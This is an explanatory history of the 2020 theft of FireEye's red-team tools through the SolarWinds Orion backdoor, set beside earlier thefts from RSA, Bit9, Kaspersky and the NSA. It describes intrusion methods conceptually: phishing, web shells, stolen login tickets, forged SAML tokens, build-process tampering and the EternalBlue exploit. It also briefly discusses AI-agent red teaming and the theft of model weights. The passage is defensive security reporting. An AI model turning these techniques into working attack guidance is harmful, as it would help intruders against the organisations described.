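# The 2020 theft of FireEye's red-team tools, and security firms as targets of espionage

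## What a red team is and what a security firm holds

In 2020 intruders broke into FireEye, a leading US computer-security firm, and copied the tools its staff used to attack clients at the clients' request. The US government attributed the wider campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Spies and criminals had stolen from security firms before and have done so since, because a firm that tests or guards many organisations holds in one place what an intruder would otherwise have to steal from each of them separately.

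The people who used FireEye's tools were a red team, a group authorised to attack an organisation as a real adversary would, to show where its defences fail. When it announced the theft, FireEye (2020) said that it had done such work for customers around the world for more than 15 years. Some organisations employ their own red team, while others hire a private red team from an outside company. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), EU law requires the largest banks under European Central Bank supervision to undergo such a test at least every three years, and they may not use their own staff as the attackers.

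### One engagement, step by step

Two public documents describe how red teams work. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is the European Central Bank's (ECB) rulebook for tests on banks and other financial firms. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran against an unnamed American infrastructure operator, at the operator's request. Private teams go through much the same steps as CISA's team.

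The client first decides what the attackers may go after. Under the ECB's rules, it picks the functions it cannot do without (ten at most, as a rule of thumb), lists the computer systems that support them, and sets at least one "flag" for each system, an objective such as reading or altering its data. Client and testers then agree rules of engagement. NIST, the US standards institute, defines these as detailed guidelines and constraints, set before the test starts, that let the team carry out defined activities without asking permission each time. The ECB wants the contract to forbid, among other things, bribing or threatening employees and disclosing the results. It also wants the contract to require the testers to keep security standards at least as strict as the client's, destroy the client's data, and notify the client if they suffer a breach themselves. Within the client, only a small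 control team knows about the exercise; the blue team learns of it afterwards.

Then the team has to get in. CISA's testers started with no knowledge of the operator's technology, so they first searched public sources for staff names, email addresses and signs of which security products the operator used. They sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One replied and ran two malicious files, but a security product the team had not known about stopped them. The team then searched the operator's internet-facing machines and found a web server with an old, unpatched service. The server also had a web shell, a small program that lets someone run commands remotely, which the team had not put there. CISA attributes the web shell in one place to a third party's earlier security assessment and in another to the operator's vulnerability disclosure programme, a scheme under which outsiders look for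 flaws and report them. On either account, an earlier tester had probably left it behind, and the team used it to get in.

A single web server is seldom of much use in itself, so most of the work is moving from it to more valuable systems. The account that ran the web server had more rights than it needed, which let the team read a shared drive containing the home folders of hundreds of users. There it found 61 private keys for logging in to other machines and a file with a working username and password in plain text. Two of the accounts whose keys it took had full control of hundreds of servers. Within a week the team had installed backdoors (hidden code that lets an intruder return to a system at will) on four machines. It used a different method on each so that a defender who found one would be less likely to find the rest.

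The team used stolen login tickets to take control of the operator's Windows network about two weeks after first getting in. A ticket is a kind of token, a digital credential that proves a user has already logged in, and it works for whoever holds it. Using a certificate from the shared drive, the team took over a server that stored the tickets of everyone who connected to it. It then forced the domain controller, the machine that checks logins for the whole network, to connect to that server, and took the controller's ticket. With that ticket, the team copied the scrambled passwords of the network's administrators, which were enough to get into nearly any of the operator's Windows machines.

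From there the team pursued its targets, reaching the administrators' workstations and a database that collected readings from industrial equipment. It found no route to the equipment itself before its three months ended. CISA had reported the web shell immediately because it judged it too dangerous to leave, and the operator's staff, hunting for whoever had used it, left the team with only four machines. Both sides then agreed that the defenders would watch the team without blocking it. The ECB's rules provide for something similar, the "leg-up", in which the client may give a stuck team access so that it can also test the defences further in. The rules allow at least 12 weeks for the attack.

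The team now writes its report. Testers under the ECB's rules log every action they take, and the ECB's *Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) makes their report and the defenders' report the basis for replaying the attack and planning repairs. People in the trade call this record of the weaknesses and how the team used them "findings". CISA's findings went well beyond software flaws. For example, the operator's security staff had warned about the outdated software on the web server, and management had accepted the risk.

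Cleaning up and retesting come last. The ECB expects testers to remove their backdoors, delete the passwords they captured (or see that the client changes them) and dispose of the data they collected. The forgotten web shell shows what can happen when someone skips this step. In one retest, CISA's team created a new administrator account, which should have set off an alert, but the alert was switched off. The operator switched it on, the team created an account again, and this time the alert appeared. Without such a check, a client can easily trust a repair that does nothing. The same operator had put a firewall in front of its outdated software but had set it only to monitor traffic, not to block any. In another exercise that CISA described, the testers worked through the weaknesses with the defenders and technical staff.

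A penetration test is narrower than a red-team exercise. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* collects seven official definitions, most of which describe assessors trying to defeat a system's security features. The ECB objects that such tests often examine a single system in isolation and do not show how a determined attacker would fare against the whole organisation, including its people and procedures. The two categories overlap, since one of NIST's definitions has testers combining weaknesses across several systems, and EU law uses "threat-led penetration testing" for what the ECB calls red teaming. The difference still matters to a thief, because a penetration test may yield a list of flaws in one product, whereas a red team's report describes a complete path that the team has already followed from the internet to the thing the client most wants to protect.

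### Four things worth stealing

A spy who breaks into a security firm may be after its attack tools, its findings about clients, its access to clients' systems, or its knowledge of the spies themselves. Uren (2025) wrote in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked* that such attempts are not new, but are now constant and larger in scale than before.

A thief who steals attack tools can use them without having to build them. FireEye said its tools ranged from short scripts that automate reconnaissance to whole frameworks for running an intrusion. Some were public tools that its staff had altered to evade basic detection, and others it had written itself. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and for which no fix exists. Tools that exploit zero-days are the most valuable, because a tool that relies on a known flaw fails against anyone who has installed the fix.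 Tools also lose value once defenders can recognise them. Security software recognises tools by using detection rules, which are patterns that match a given tool or behaviour. A firm that knows which tools were stolen can write such rules and give them away, as FireEye did, calling them countermeasures.

A thief who steals a client's findings gains a tested route into that client, which works until the client closes it. These records can be stored in more places than a client might expect. CISA's team ran its operation from servers rented from several cloud companies, and those servers "retained all assessment data", though the team encrypted its traffic and put the stored data behind a further login. Under the ECB's rules, a threat-intelligence report on the client also exists before the attack begins. It can list employees' passwords, vulnerable software and ways into the building. The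 ECB has everyone refer to the client by a code name because the findings may be so detailed. That helps against a casual leak, but probably much less against an intelligence service that has the full report, because it could often work out which client the report described.

A thief who gains access to clients' systems through a security firm can use it to attack those clients. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder reaches a target by first compromising a supplier whose software or access the target trusts. The intruders reached FireEye in the same way, through network-monitoring software from SolarWinds. A red team has access to a client's systems only during an engagement, through backdoors and captured passwords, while a firm that sells protective software has it for as long as the customer stays. SentinelOne, a US maker of such software, describes attempts on itself in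 *Top Tier Target*. The paper explains that whoever controls the console from which a customer manages the product can switch off protections and suppress alerts. Criminals also want the software so that they can test their malware against it in private until nothing is detected.

A spy who steals a security firm's research on spies can learn which of his own operations the firm has noticed and what traces gave them away, and then change his methods. In an NPR interview carried by GBH, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, pointed to this work when asked about the moment he learned of the break-in. "What we do is we track attackers and quite frankly, we out them," he said.

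A thief can use stolen tools against anyone, and the firm can publicly warn everyone at once. If the thief takes findings or access instead, the danger is to particular clients, who depend on the firm to notice the theft and tell them.

### FireEye and Mandiant

FireEye had all four kinds of asset because it combined two companies. Ashar Aziz, a former engineer at Sun Microsystems, founded FireEye in 2004. It sold security products, starting with appliances that opened incoming internet traffic inside a sealed-off virtual computer to check whether it was harmful before letting it through. Mandia, a former US Air Force officer, founded Mandiant the same year to do incident response, which meant investigating break-ins for governments and large companies. Mandiant became famous in 2013 for tracing intrusions at at least 141 organisations to a unit of the Chinese army. FireEye bought Mandiant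 for $1 billion late that year, and Mandia took charge of the combined firm in 2016. Its investigators worked on the break-ins at Target, JPMorgan Chase and Sony Pictures. The 15 years of red-team work that FireEye mentioned in 2020 must go back to Mandiant's early days, since FireEye did not sell its first product until 2010.

FireEye and Mandiant split soon after the theft. In June 2021 the firm agreed to sell its products business and the FireEye name to investors led by the private equity firm Symphony Technology Group for $1.2 billion. SearchSecurity's *FireEye and Mandiant part ways in $1.2B deal* reported that 1,300 employees would go with the products and 2,150 with Mandiant, where Mandia stayed as chief executive. An analyst it quoted attributed the sale to a fall in product revenue of about 15 per cent in two years. Symphony merged FireEye with the business arm of McAfee, the antivirus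 company, and renamed the result Trellix in 2022. That September, Google bought Mandiant, including the consulting business that red-teaming belonged to, for $5.4 billion.

Mandia left Mandiant in 2024 and has since started Armadin, which sells red-teaming by AI agents. SecurityWeek's *Kevin Mandia’s Armadin Launches With $190 Million in Funding* quotes one of his co-founders on the aim of keeping a nation-state-calibre attacker inside every network around the clock. If clients adopt this, a tester's access will no longer lapse after three months, and the findings will always be current.

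AI developers have a strong reason to want this sort of testing. Much of a developer's value lies in its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A private red team hired to reach the weights would, if it succeeded, end up with a written account of how to reach them and, for some weeks, the access to do it. The firm would hold both on its own computers, alongside similar material from its other clients, and intelligence services have stolen from such firms before.

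## Security firms and agencies robbed before 2020

Spies had been breaking into security firms to reach their customers for nearly ten years before the SVR broke into FireEye. RSA, which made login devices, lost the secrets behind them in 2011. Bit9, which sold software that blocks unknown programs, lost control of its digital signature in 2012, and Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, found spies reading its research in 2015. The US National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic spying service, then lost a large collection of attack tools, which other people used to do billions of dollars of damage.

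### RSA's login devices

RSA belonged to EMC, an American data-storage company, and was best known for SecurID, a key fob whose screen shows a new number about once a minute. To log in, an employee types that number along with a username and a PIN. The fob calculates the number from the time and a secret value called a seed. The employer's server holds the same seed, does the same calculation and checks that the results match. Anyone with a copy of the seed can work out the number without having the fob. RSA kept copies of its customers' seeds, so a thief who reached them could undermine fobs in thousands of organisations at once.

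The intruders got into RSA by email, and apart from one zero-day, their methods were not very advanced. *How We Found the File That Was Used to Hack RSA* (Hyppönen, 2011) reports that they wrote to one EMC employee on 3 March 2011 and copied in three others. Hyppönen's colleague at the Finnish security firm F-Secure found the message that August in a collection of tens of millions of malware samples. It was disguised as a note from a recruitment website, with one line of text and a spreadsheet named "2011 Recruitment plan". An object in the spreadsheet exploited a zero-day in Adobe Flash to install a backdoor, which gave the intruders control of the computer and of every network drive its user could open. According to *RSA/EMC* (Wanner, 2011), which draws on RSA's own account of the break-in, the malware then captured logins for other accounts to reach more valuable targets.

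RSA detected the attack while it was in progress, which was unusual. In *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee, its executive chairman, Coviello (2011), cited a Verizon study in which 86 per cent of victims had learned of their breach from someone else. Even so, the intruders took information about SecurID, as RSA told customers in an open letter on 17 March, two weeks after the email. RSA was confident that this information would not allow a "successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer, but warned that someone might use it in a broader attack. It did not tell the public what the information was.

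Officials and reporters later gave different accounts of what the intruders took. In *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012), the head of US Cyber Command told senators that the intruders had compromised the security of the fobs' algorithm. At the same hearing he blamed China and spoke of stolen "underlying software", according to Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012). Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin* reports, from a talk by a Lockheed security official, that the intruders took the seed database. Theft of the seeds fits the later events best, since replacing a fob replaces its stolen seed but would not fix a broken algorithm. In 2021 former RSA staff, whose ten-year confidentiality agreements had expired, told Andy Greenberg of *Wired* that the intruders had stolen the seeds.

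RSA's reassurance was accurate in a narrow sense, because a thief with the seeds still needs an employee's username and PIN, and has to know which fob that employee carries. To get this information, the intruders broke into a smaller company that supplied Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor. They then logged in to Lockheed's network as one of the supplier's users, using that person's SecurID number. MPR News' *Lockheed attack highlights rise in cyber espionage* (2011) carried a statement in which Lockheed dated the attack to 21 May. That was eleven weeks after the email to EMC.

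Lockheed said at the time that it had detected the attack "almost immediately", but its director of cybersecurity, Steve Adegbite, gave a different account in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). "We almost missed it," he said, because the intruder looked like a new person in the department. Lockheed noticed the intruder because the supposed supplier repeatedly tried and failed to open things that had nothing to do with the job, and began moving data out in stages. Lockheed watched for a while, then shut the intruder out. Adegbite said that no information was lost.

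It is less clear how many other contractors the thieves attacked. In a leaked memo dated 6 April, executives at L-3 Communications said they believed that intruders had used the RSA data against the company. eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens* relayed a Reuters report that these intruders had produced login codes from a cloned fob. Northrop Grumman, another contractor, cut off remote access to its network without warning on 26 May. Yet Coviello said in October that he knew of only one case in which the stolen data had played a part. The attack on Lockheed is the only one that both RSA and the victim confirmed. In an email quoted in The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011), Lockheed called the RSA theft "a direct contributing factor". If L-3's executives were right, the thieves were using the data within three weeks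 of RSA's announcement.

RSA had quietly begun replacing fobs for defence companies before the attack on Lockheed. It made a wider offer only in June, after confirming the link between the theft and the attack, in a letter reproduced in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011). Richard Stiennon, an industry analyst, complained in Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* that RSA had told customers too little for them to protect themselves. The complaint seems fair, since customers who knew that the seeds had been stolen would have wanted new fobs in March. Cyber Command had every RSA fob in the Defense Department replaced without waiting. Alexander reported a year later that it had seen no intrusion there connected with the theft, and he partly credited the replacement.

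Lockheed alone replaced 45,000 fobs. EMC's finance chief said in Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID* that the company had spent that sum on new fobs and on monitoring customers' transactions. RSA's business hardly suffered at first. EMC (2011) reported that RSA's revenue for the quarter in which all this became public was 13 per cent higher than a year earlier.

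### Bit9's signature

Antivirus software looks for known malware. Bit9, a Massachusetts company, sold software that let a computer run only programs on an approved list, which also stopped malware that no antivirus company had yet seen. Its customers included the US government and at least 30 of the hundred largest American companies. The software would also run any file that carried Bit9's own digital signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that any computer can check. Anyone who could sign files as Bit9 could therefore run programs that the software would otherwise have blocked.

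The intruders broke in through Bit9's public website in July 2012 using SQL injection, a common attack that involves typing database commands into a web page that should accept only ordinary text. An employee had recently started a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, that held an old signing key. Bit9 had not used the key since January, but its customers' software still trusted it. Bit9 admitted on its blog and to KrebsOnSecurity (2013), reporter Brian Krebs's news site, that the intruders had got in through "a handful of computers" on which it had failed to install its own product.

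The intruders signed 32 or 33 malicious files, depending on the account. Krebs tracked down two of them, signed on 13 and 25 July 2012, for KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013). After the July signings, Bit9 happened to switch the virtual machine off, and it stayed off until the winter. Bit9 gave this as the reason it had noticed nothing, according to Softpedia's *Bit9 Says Its Systems Had Been Compromised Since July 2012*. That explains only part of the delay, since the intruders had come in through a web server, which was a different machine. Bit9 learned of the theft from an outsider on 29 January 2013, at least 200 days after the first file was signed.

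At least three customers received the signed malware. Bit9 would not name them. Its chief technology officer, Harry Sverdlove, called them "non-critical infrastructure entities", but *Hidden Lynx*, a study by the antivirus company Symantec of the group it held responsible, traced the malware into the defence industry. One of the programs was HiKit, which hides an intruder's other files and opens a backdoor. Mandiant, not yet part of FireEye, had described HiKit in August 2012 after finding it at American defence contractors.

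Sverdlove said that the intruders had attacked Bit9 because they could not get at its customers directly. This explanation suited Bit9, and several of Krebs's readers pointed out that Sverdlove had offered no proof. But Symantec, a competitor with no reason to flatter Bit9, reached the same view. According to Symantec, a group it calls Hidden Lynx was already attacking American defence contractors in June 2012, found Bit9's software blocking it at some of them, and decided to get around the software by breaking into Bit9. Within weeks it was signing files there. Like RSA's intruders, Hidden Lynx seems to have treated the security firm as an obstacle to reaching other targets.

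Bit9 announced the theft on 8 February 2013, an hour after Krebs called to ask about it. The company later gave antivirus companies the fingerprints of the signed files so their products could find them. Each fingerprint matches only one exact file, while the detection rules FireEye published in 2020 can also catch altered copies.

### Kaspersky's research

On 10 June 2015 Kaspersky announced that spies had been in its network for months. They wanted to find out what the company knew about espionage. Kaspersky named their malware Duqu 2.0, after a spying program from 2011 that shared code with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

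Kaspersky traced the intrusion to an employee in one of its smaller Asian offices. It suspected a phishing email but could not prove it, because the intruders had wiped the employee's mailbox and browsing history. They then used a flaw in the way Windows checks logins to make themselves administrators of the network. This let them install Duqu 2.0 on other machines, where it ran almost entirely in memory and left very little on the disk for antivirus software to scan. Restarting a computer removed the malware, but the intruders could infect the computer again from a server that had stayed on. Kaspersky believed they had used three zero-days in all. Microsoft fixed the last one the day before the announcement. Kaspersky had found the intruders while testing, on its own network, a new product for detecting this sort of attack.

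Kaspersky said the intruders looked for its current investigations, detection methods and designs for new products. Its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, called the attack foolish because it exposed very expensive malware to the people best able to analyze it. But months of reading a leading antivirus company's research may well have been worth that exposure. Nobody has shown publicly that the spies changed their malware in response to what they read, and such changes would be hard for outsiders to detect.

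In October 2017, *The New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence officers had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use the company's antivirus software to search customers' computers for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Israel warned the United States, which in September 2017 ordered its civilian agencies to remove the software. Kaspersky denied having helped any government to spy. If the report is right, breaking into one antivirus company let Israel see what Russian spies were doing on computers all over the world.

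A much smaller theft affected FireEye itself that summer, when someone used passwords from earlier breaches to get into a Mandiant analyst's personal online accounts and published documents from them.

### The NSA's tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put a set of hacking tools online and offered to auction more. The tools attacked firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network, and the newest files dated from 2013. Cisco, which made some of the firewalls, confirmed within days that one tool used a flaw it had not known about. The NSA has never publicly acknowledged the tools as its own, but *The Intercept* found that a tracking code in them also appeared in an unpublished NSA manual, which was among the documents former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

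The public still does not know how the tools got out. Reuters reported in 2016 that investigators were considering whether, about three years earlier, an NSA operator had carelessly left them on a remote computer where others found them. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home a huge number of secret files. He went to prison for keeping them, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers.

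The most damaging release came on 14 April 2017 and included EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows handled the first version of SMB, the protocol Windows computers use to share files and printers. When a computer received a certain kind of list over SMB, Windows had to convert it to another format, but it miscalculated the memory needed and set aside too little. An attacker could send a specially built list that overflowed into neighbouring memory and made the computer run the attacker's code with the highest privileges. The attack needed no password, and nobody using the computer had to click on anything. The NSA's operators used EternalBlue to install DoublePulsar, a backdoor that was also leaked.

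Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg of *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March, a month before the exploit became public, but many Windows users did not install it in that time.

On 12 May, 28 days after the release, someone launched WannaCry. Like other ransomware, it encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 to restore them. EternalBlue made it a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Each infected machine searched its own network and random internet addresses for computers that accepted SMB connections, then broke into those without the fix and installed WannaCry. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted some 200,000 victims in 150 countries within days. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts,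 and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread on the day of the launch by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and distributed the malware as an update. Once inside an organisation, it used EternalBlue and a related NSA exploit on machines without the fix. It also took passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, so a single unpatched machine could bring down a network of patched ones. NotPetya was disguised as ransomware, but victims had no working way to get their files back. In 2018 Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the White House estimated the damage at more than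 $10 billion, and that the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck were among the worst hit. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to Russia's military.

The leaked NSA exploit, EternalBlue, was only part of the cause of each attack. WannaCry depended on it far more than NotPetya did. NotPetya's makers also had a poisoned software update and a way to steal passwords, and would have done considerable harm in Ukraine without it. Both attacks came after Microsoft had patched the flaw, which shows that a stolen tool can stay dangerous for months after its exploit stops being a zero-day.

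Symantec reported in *Buckeye* (2019) that a spying group of that name had used a version of the NSA's DoublePulsar tool more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. The group, which other researchers link to China, used the tool in Hong Kong and Belgium from March 2016 and delivered it with its own exploit, which differed from the NSA's. Symantec therefore thought the group had most likely seen an NSA attack in network traffic and rebuilt the tool from what it had recorded, though Symantec did not rule out theft.

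*The Story of Jian* (2021), by the Israeli security company Check Point, describes a second case. APT31, another group linked to China, had copied an NSA exploit that gives an intruder who is already on a Windows machine full control of it. According to Check Point, APT31 made the copy in 2014 and was using it by 2015 at the latest. Lockheed Martin's security team caught someone using the exploit, and the company reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017. Neither Symantec nor Check Point could show exactly how the groups got the tools. If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, though, an attacker can lose a tool by using it against someone who is watching for attacks. A red team takes the same risk when a real intruder is already watching the client's network.

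### The lessons defenders drew

People in the security industry recognised quite early that intruders could use security firms to reach other targets. Coviello told Congress in 2011 that intruders were attacking one organisation to attack another, and that companies should assume someone would get in. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, described the RSA and Bit9 thefts to KrebsOnSecurity as attacks on the supply chain and expected more. Lockheed had decided to spend less on keeping intruders out and more on stopping them from taking anything. After the Bit9 theft, Dark Reading's *Bit9 Breach Boosts Calls For Attack Intel-Sharing Among Targeted Security Vendors* (2013) reported calls for security firms to share information about attacks on them.

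The NSA's loss started an argument about governments that keep zero-days to themselves. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. That November the White House published the rules by which American agencies decide whether to report a flaw to its maker or keep it secret. The rules cover flaws known to the government, but not a private company's attack tools or its records of clients' weaknesses, even though intruders had copied databases of unfixed bugs from Microsoft in 2013 and from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, by 2015.

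Most of the advice concerned products that stay in customers' networks permanently, such as fobs, lists of approved software and antivirus programs. None of the well-known thefts had exposed a red team's findings, and people had publicly discussed much less what a consultancy should do if it lost them. The industry also hadn't settled how soon, or in how much detail, a firm should tell customers that it had lost something of theirs. RSA disclosed its breach in two weeks but withheld the most important detail. Bit9 disclosed its breach ten days after it was tipped off, following a call from a reporter.

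Jaime Blasco, a researcher at the security company AlienVault, claimed in Dark Reading's *Bit9's Delicate Disclosure Dance A Sign Of The Times* that intruders had broken into three or four security companies larger than Bit9 in the previous year, and that none of them had announced it. He didn't name the companies, so nobody can check the claim. If he was right, defenders could learn from only a minority of the thefts.

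## How Russian intelligence entered FireEye and was found

Outsiders know much more about the theft from FireEye than about most of the earlier ones, mainly because Mandia described it to Congress. He testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 23 February 2021 (*Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary*, 2022) and before two House committees three days later. The intruders came in through Orion, a program from the Texas company SolarWinds that lets technicians monitor every server, firewall and printer on a network from one screen. Orion needs wide access to do this, and thousands of organisations had given it that access. Mandia guessed that the intruders had started with the organisations they wanted to reach, looked for suppliers those organisations shared, and picked SolarWinds from a list of five or ten.

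### A backdoor in a software update

In February 2021 SolarWinds still did not know how the intruders had first got into its own network. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, said in the House Oversight and Homeland Security Committees' *Weathering the Storm* (2021) that the intruders might have guessed a password, stolen one, or used a flaw in another company's software that SolarWinds ran.

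Their next steps are clearer. They tampered with the build process, which turns source code, the text that programmers write, into files a computer can run. They left Orion's source code itself unchanged. SolarWinds then digitally signed the finished files. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike, who examined the attack for SolarWinds, explained the method in NPR's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack*. The intruders planted a small program that waited for a build to start. At the last moment it swapped one of SolarWinds' files for a temporary file containing a backdoor, and the build continued as usual.

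A programmer who checked the source code beforehand would have found nothing wrong. The signature didn't reveal the malware either, because it proved only that the update had come from SolarWinds. Bit9's intruders had needed its signing key, but SolarWinds unknowingly signed the malware itself. Mandia, Meyers and Ramakrishna warned that the same method would work at other software companies, because many build their products in much the same way.

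The intruders tested their method before using it. Meyers traced the test to 12 September 2019, when they inserted a few harmless lines of code that returned a zero or a one depending on which of two kinds of processor a computer had. Mandia dated this dry run to October, perhaps because that was when the altered version reached customers. The test showed that code they inserted into the build would appear in the finished product. They returned in February 2020 with the backdoor that became known as SUNBURST, and SolarWinds sent it out in updates between March and June. Mandia said it had compromised over 17,000 companies, while SolarWinds said 18,000 customers might have downloaded it.

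By Mandia's account, SUNBURST did nothing for its first 11 days on a machine, so that a technician who spotted odd traffic would be unlikely to connect it with the update. It then searched for nearly 50 security products, including FireEye's own, and shut them down, which it could do because it had the highest privileges on the machine. Its messages to the intruders resembled Orion's normal traffic and included a short profile of the infected network, which helped the intruders decide which victims to steal from.

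The intruders went no further in most of those networks. By February 2021 the government knew of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that they had stolen from. Microsoft counted 60 victims, 82 per cent of them outside government, but it could see only customers who used its cloud services. Some victims, up to 30 per cent according to *The Wall Street Journal*, had no connection with SolarWinds. Mandia said that the intruders had most often got into these victims' networks by trying passwords from earlier breaches at other companies.

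The Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a machine that could not reach the internet, so the SUNBURST malware there could not contact its makers and was useless to them. Senator Ron Wyden argued that other agencies should have taken the same basic precaution, and Ramakrishna confirmed that Orion did not need the internet for its regular work. Mandia called the advice sound in theory but cumbersome in practice. He said FireEye carried out more than 600 red-team exercises a year and a firewall had never stopped one of them. But Mandia was talking about firewalls in general, while Wyden was asking about a single server with no reason to contact outsiders, and on that narrower point Wyden had the better argument. FireEye's own Orion server must have been able to reach the internet, or the intruders could not have used it.

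### Inside FireEye's network

The intruders first went after the credentials FireEye's employees used to log in. Mandia said they took keys and tokens and got past two-factor authentication, which requires a code from the employee's phone as well as a password. They could then log in the way employees did and no longer needed SUNBURST.

In some of the campaign's other break-ins, the intruders also forged login tokens. Many companies run a server that checks an employee's login and then issues a signed token for cloud services. Anyone who steals the server's signing key can issue tokens in any employee's name, without the employee's password or phone. Researchers had described this technique, known as Golden SAML, in 2017. Brad Smith of Microsoft told senators that it was used in 15 per cent of the cases his company examined. It is unclear whether the FireEye break-in was one of them.

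FireEye knew Golden SAML well, having released two free tools in 2019 that automated it. Wyden asked whom the company had warned. Mandia (2021), in *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc*, replied that FireEye had sent no formal warning because it regarded Golden SAML as a technique, not a flaw in a product. Its staff had raised it informally with a Microsoft employee, at two public conferences, and in a talk at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. Nobody has shown publicly that the intruders used FireEye's two tools, which they could have downloaded without breaking into the company.

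With working credentials, the intruders moved on to FireEye's email and documents, which the company kept in Microsoft's Office 365. They targeted particular people, mainly those who worked with the government, searched for keywords, took the documents that matched and left. Mandia contrasted this with intruders who go through every file on a computer in alphabetical order. He inferred that someone had given these intruders a list of what to collect, which is how an intelligence service works. Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021) reported that they mainly wanted information on specific government customers.

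According to Mandia, the intruders took some of FireEye's red-team tools only after they had gotten into its mail. That order suggests that they would have broken into FireEye even if it had owned no attack tools. It doesn't prove that the tools mattered less to them, because mail may have been the easiest thing to reach with the credentials they had.

An intruder who logs in with valid credentials leaves little for security software to detect. Such software can recognise malware or a connection to a server with a bad reputation, but at FireEye the only trace was that somebody had logged in as an employee. Most of the company's staff were working from home during the pandemic, so a login from outside the office gave little reason for suspicion.

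The intruders also chose their credentials carefully. A common shortcut, used by CISA's testers in their exercise, is to capture an administrator's account that opens nearly everything. Mandia compared that to taking a hotel's master key. FireEye's intruders instead got a separate key for each room they wanted to enter. This was slower, but no single account was suddenly used all over the network. It also avoided the failed access attempts that had exposed Lockheed's intruder in 2011.

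Smith listed five measures that victims could have taken, including two-factor authentication and giving each employee access only to what the job requires. He said an organisation that had taken all five would probably have suffered almost no damage. That seems optimistic. Smith's company, Microsoft, sells products for several of the measures, and FireEye used two-factor authentication, which the intruders got around. Still, narrow access rights would at least have forced them to steal more credentials.

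Dwell time is the time between an intruder's arrival and discovery. For FireEye, Mandia put it first at "a couple months" and then, in the same answer, at several months. The intruders might spend three hours in the network one day, stay away for a week and come back for a couple of hours. Mandia attributed the gaps to their having at least 60 other victims to attend to. At that rate, they were active inside FireEye for perhaps a few dozen hours, so a dwell time of months greatly overstates the defenders' chances to catch them.

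### The second phone

FireEye found the intruders in late November 2020 because of an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes, according to Mandia (2021) in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*. People often register a second phone when a popular new model comes out, but a member of the security team called the employee anyway, and he had not registered one.

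Registering a second phone was a rare slip by the intruders. When they logged in as an employee, they left the same traces he would have left, so nobody could easily tell their logins from his. But the employee could tell that the second phone wasn't his. FireEye's software raised the alert, but the discovery depended on someone asking him about the phone.

Mandia attended a briefing shortly afterwards and called a board meeting the same day. The case reminded him of what he believed were Russian intelligence intrusions that he had investigated for the US Air Force from 1996 to 1998. Just before Thanksgiving (26 November), he visited the NSA at Fort Meade about the case. He was sure that FireEye was not the first victim, but he had heard nothing from anyone else. "The silence was deafening," he told Dark Reading. He also told the senators that a company in this position shouldn't rely on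 email because it doesn't know whether its email is secure.

The NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, said in October 2021 that the visit had helped his agency confirm the attack and work out important technical details. He credited an NSA team with finding new malware and helping to end the campaign. FireEye says its own staff found SUNBURST. Nakasone may have meant different malware, or the NSA may have found SUNBURST independently; he did not specify.

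FireEye, which had responded to about 1,000 break-ins in 2020, assigned about 100 people to investigate its own. Most of them had spent around 10,000 hours on such work. They gathered the internet addresses from which the intruders had connected and showed them to Microsoft and American intelligence agencies, none of which had seen the addresses in use before. This fits what CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told the senators: the intruders used separate addresses for each victim so that the discovery of one break-in would not expose the rest.

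On 8 December FireEye announced that a state had hacked it and stolen red-team tools, and published rules for detecting the tools. It had already told its government customers. Its outside lawyers had advised that it had no legal duty to disclose the theft at that point, but Mandia thought a security company had to, because its business depends on trust. The announcement came about two weeks after the phone alert, roughly as long as RSA took between the first email and its open letter.

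Mandia admitted that FireEye had begun sharing technical information about the attack before it knew what had been stolen. This is uncomfortable for a security firm's clients, because even a firm that reports a break-in quickly and honestly may be unable to tell them for weeks whether their records were taken.

### The search through Orion

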